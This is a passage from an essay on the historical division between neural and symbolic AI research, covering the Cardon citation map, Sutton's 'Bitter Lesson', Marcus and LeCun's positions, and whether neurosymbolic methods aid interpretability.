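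Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied that a network can represent structure without storing separate symbols. In a simple case of his method, John is the pair of numbers (3, 1) and Mary is (1, 2). To represent "John loves Mary", the network stores their sum, (4, 3), and the lover minus the loved, (2, −1). Adding these two pairs and halving the result gives (3, 1), so John is the lover. For "Mary loves John", the second pair would be (−2, 1), and the same calculation gives Mary. The method brought symbolic structure into neural networks more than thirty years ago, but it does little for interpretability, because nobody can tell what 4, 3, 2 and −1 represent without knowing the code.

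By 1991 Minsky himself wanted to combine the traditions. In an essay for *AI Magazine*, he argued that AI would need both, because networks were poor at reasoning and logical systems were poor at using loose associations. His change of mind seems to have done little to bring the traditions together, which suggests that winning over leading researchers is not enough.

Neural researchers next faced opposition from people who also worked on learning from data. From about 1995 to 2007, conferences often rejected the neural researchers' papers, and Cardon and colleagues report that the core group's only institutional support came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The fashionable alternative was the support vector machine, whose training error forms a single bowl, so training is certain to find the lowest point. Critics considered neural networks disqualified because their error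 has many dips and training may stop in the wrong one.

In 2012 a neural network from Hinton's group won a major image recognition contest by about ten percentage points. One researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues recalls that the computer vision researchers present had believed in understanding why each part of a system was there, and had just been beaten by a black box with 100 million parameters. Cardon and colleagues conclude that neural researchers persuaded the field to give up intelligibility in return for better predictions. Opposition to neural networks faded quickly once they had clearly won a shared test. There is no comparable test of interpretability on which systems combining neural and symbolic methods could prove themselves.

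### What the citation map can show

To make the map, Cardon and colleagues searched the Web of Science database in February 2018 for publications on the topic "artificial intelligence" and found 27,656. (Toosi and colleagues wrongly describe these in their caption as publications with the phrase in the title.) They took the 100 authors cited most in these publications and linked those regularly cited together. An algorithm for finding closely linked groups then divided the network in two. Hinton, Yann LeCun and David Rumelhart are in one group, and McCarthy, Minsky, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell are in the other.

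Papers usually cite authors together because those authors worked on the same subject. A paper on planning has reason to cite McCarthy, and one on reading handwriting has reason to cite LeCun, even if the writers of both papers admire both men. A similar map of medicine would presumably separate heart specialists from skin specialists, and that separation would not be evidence of hostility between them.

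The map doesn't show who agreed with whom, as its two groups confirm. Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, two of the best-known critics of symbolic AI, are on the symbolic side because papers about symbolic AI cite its critics. Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of the support vector machine, is on the connectionist side, along with the researchers whose papers were rejected by supporters of support vector machines. The worst exclusion the interviewees remember therefore took place within the connectionist side.

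The search also missed much of the neural literature. In the same month, Cardon and colleagues collected 106,278 publications by searching for terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning". At least 78,622 of these, or 74%, did not mention artificial intelligence in the fields that the AI search covered, since that search found only 27,656 publications in total. The missing publications probably include work by people who avoided the name of a discipline that had rejected them. The map also combines publications from many years, so it can't show whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

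The map is fair evidence that two literatures existed, but it doesn't show why they were separate or that the separation prevented anyone from building a combined system.

### The argument that symbols are a mistake

Many neural researchers would say that they avoid symbols because symbols don't help. The usual authority for this view is Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton's argument has four steps:

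1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

The underlying reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose its cost halves every two years, and expert knowledge makes a chess program as strong as a plain one with eight times the computation. The plain program catches up after three halvings, or six years. If the expert program is too complicated to make good use of faster machines, the plain one then overtakes it.

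Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

Two of these examples complicate the use of the essay against symbolic AI as a whole. Searching through possible chess moves is a classic symbolic method, and Sutton recommends search as strongly as learning. He objects to knowledge that people put in by hand. The chess program Stockfish fits his advice because it combines a neural network that learns with a search through a tree of permitted moves. Scientific American, in an article first published by Nature, presents this combination as a counterexample to his essay.

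Sutton told Nature that the lesson still holds and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". This is a serious objection to Cyc and to a concept bottleneck model whose concepts a committee chose, but a weaker one to rules that a system learns for itself. Sutton also criticizes neural researchers, so he is probably not just defending their camp. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two men argue that AI agents should learn continually from their own experience, and they call synthetic data, which neural researchers commonly use, "a big mistake".

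Supporters of combined systems often reply that symbols save data. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, told Nature that a pure neural network would need 700,000 examples to answer questions about objects in a scene with 99% accuracy. Her combined system needs a tenth as many, and reaches 92% with a hundredth. These savings are consistent with the second step of Sutton's argument, which accepts that built-in knowledge helps while resources are short. They count against his argument only where more data will never be available, as with a rare disease.

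LeCun's objection is more technical. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that training basically requires every module to be differentiable, so that errors at the output can correct earlier parts. He saw no need for a special mechanism to manipulate symbols, because people have "patterns of activities in neurons" rather than discrete symbols. Nature reports that he has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural network learning.

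This is wrong as a general claim, because Logic Tensor Networks, DeepProbLog and I-MLE all train networks together with rules, though with some drawbacks. LeCun himself wants networks to reason, probably by satisfying constraints, and told the interviewer, "You can call this neurosymbolic if you want." So part of the disagreement is about words. In the same article, Luís Lamb complains that researchers spend too much effort on terminology and on defending their own approach.

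### What Marcus and d'Avila Garcez reply

*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) distinguishes networks designed to carry out symbolic operations from those designed to do without them. Marcus says the second kind dominates because of a "sociological fact", not logical necessity. He illustrates the prevailing attitude with a 2015 remark by Hinton, who compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, which physicists once wrongly believed carried light. Marcus is right that an unpopular approach can still work, but contempt for an idea doesn't show that contempt held it back. Hinton had also spent decades finding that networks did better without symbols.

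Marcus's forecasts have given his opponents another reason to discount him. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (July 2024), he predicted that generative AI "will soon flame out". Little more than two years later, a language model wrote the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This counts against his forecast, but because Lean checked the proof, it also supports his recommendation to combine neural and symbolic AI. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he had already accused leading figures in machine learning of holding neurosymbolic AI back and then proving it right by accident.

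Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, also reject the idea that "scaling is all you need". D'Avila Garcez does too, and wrote in December 2025 that this approach "has failed". The mathematical results of 2026 make that hard to defend as a claim about performance. He proposes instead to scale up a repeated cycle of training a network a little, extracting rules from it, reasoning with them, and putting the result back into a smaller network. He expects this to need less data and energy, and to let experts ask what-if questions along the way, which would remain a benefit even if larger networks keep improving.

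Sutton writes only about what works best and never mentions interpretability. His four examples are tasks with a clear score, in which hardly anyone needs a reason for each answer. A rejected loan applicant does need a reason, and the better performance of a less readable system does not give her one.

The argument becomes relevant again if interpretability reduces accuracy, as it did when a driving system got slightly worse at choosing actions after learning the true concepts. Sutton's third step implies that such losses will grow. A fixed list of concepts for reading X-rays might reduce accuracy very little today, but much more once networks can detect signs of disease that nobody has named. He also thinks that the contents of minds are too complex for simple descriptions. If he is right, a description short enough for a person to read will always leave something out. A hospital could reasonably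 accept that loss, but would have to measure it regularly.

### Institutions and money

Separate conferences and journals, which d'Avila Garcez blames for slow progress, can keep researchers apart even when nobody is hostile. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb also cite differences in terminology, preconceived opinions, "perhaps idleness", and that science normally rewards people for work within their own specialty. Training is probably another barrier, because someone who wants to build a system like DeepProbLog has to learn logic programming, probability and deep learning. This takes longer than learning one of them and may not lead to a job in any of the three.

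These explanations are plausible, but d'Avila Garcez and Lamb do not measure the delay. It is also unclear how much support an unpopular approach needs, since neural researchers in the early 2000s relied on one Canadian programme and their approach later came to dominate the field.

Neurosymbolic research has more backing than that. IBM promotes it as a path to human-level AI. In 2022 DARPA announced Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a programme to fund hybrid systems that people can trust. In July 2025 a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, brought together 34 experts on deep learning and knowledge graphs. Its title, *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, suggests another argument about terminology. d'Avila Garcez still complains that the leading AI companies have not made the approach mainstream. They can spend far more than any public programme, so their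 lack of interest may matter more than old grudges in universities. But companies with that much money and strong competitors also have good reason to adopt a method that works.

### Whether the gap is closing

According to Nature, the computer scientist Brandon Colelough found that publications on neurosymbolic AI began to rise steeply in about 2021. The review by Stan and colleagues also found far more hybrid systems in recent years. Opinion seems favourable too. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked its members whether neural networks alone could reach human-level intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought that AI would need extensive use of symbolic methods. AAAI members may not be typical, though, and the question was about intelligence, not about whether people can understand the result.

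A rise in neurosymbolic papers doesn't prove that the neural and symbolic communities are merging. The total number of AI articles grew about twelvefold between 2000 and 2020, so a topic can grow quickly without increasing its share of AI research. Neurosymbolic researchers could also become a third community if they mostly write for one another. They already have a journal, *Neurosymbolic AI*, and their annual workshop had become a conference by 2025.

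A better test would be to redraw Cardon and colleagues' map for successive years and see how often papers cite both sides. Suppose that in one year, 300 of 1,000 AI papers cite a leading neural researcher and 200 cite a leading symbolic one. If the two choices were unrelated, about 0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 60 papers would cite both. If only 15 do, the ratio of actual to expected papers is 0.25. A rise in this ratio towards 1 over the years would mean that the division was closing, at least in what people read.

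Meeting in person has not been enough to end the division. At the AAAI conference in 2020, Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, discussed reasoning with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb saw "a clear convergence" and called the conference a turning point. But LeCun later rejected symbolic mechanisms in an interview with Communications of the ACM.

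AI companies have combined neural and symbolic methods without waiting for the two research communities to come together, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. For the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic used Lean and Mathlib, which hundreds of mathematicians and programmers had built for their own purposes. Claude had to write code that Lean would accept, but Anthropic and those builders did not have to agree on a theory of intelligence or attend the same conferences. They could rely on a shared formal language instead of a shared community, so the division doesn't prevent the methods from converging.

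### How much the division explains

Researchers who know both traditions well discovered most of the technical problems, which suggests that the division is not the main obstacle. Luc De Raedt, who helped create DeepProbLog, also helped prove that training with probabilistic logic is intractable in general. Marconato and colleagues, who showed that networks can learn the wrong meanings for their symbols, also build and test combined systems. More goodwill from neural researchers would not remove either problem, though more people working on them might find better remedies sooner.

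d'Avila Garcez regrets the division as much as anyone, but he doesn't call it the main obstacle to his own plan. He reserves that place for extracting knowledge from trained networks, which he calls "the main bottleneck", and he thinks the task may be impossible for large language models. Even the 2021 survey that Toosi and colleagues cite for the promise of neurosymbolic AI, *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, puts a technical matter at the centre, which is how to represent discrete symbols in the continuous spaces in which networks work.

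The division therefore looks like a secondary cause. It probably delayed combined systems by leaving few people to work on them, and it still makes relevant research hard to find, as Stan and colleagues discovered when compiling their review.

For interpretability, the division between people who build combined systems and people who run experiments on users may do more harm than the one between neural and symbolic researchers. The scarcity of user studies suggests that the first two groups seldom work together. Neural and symbolic researchers could agree on everything and still not know whether a weld inspector makes better decisions with a trace. To find out, they need colleagues who can run the experiment and a factory willing to take part.
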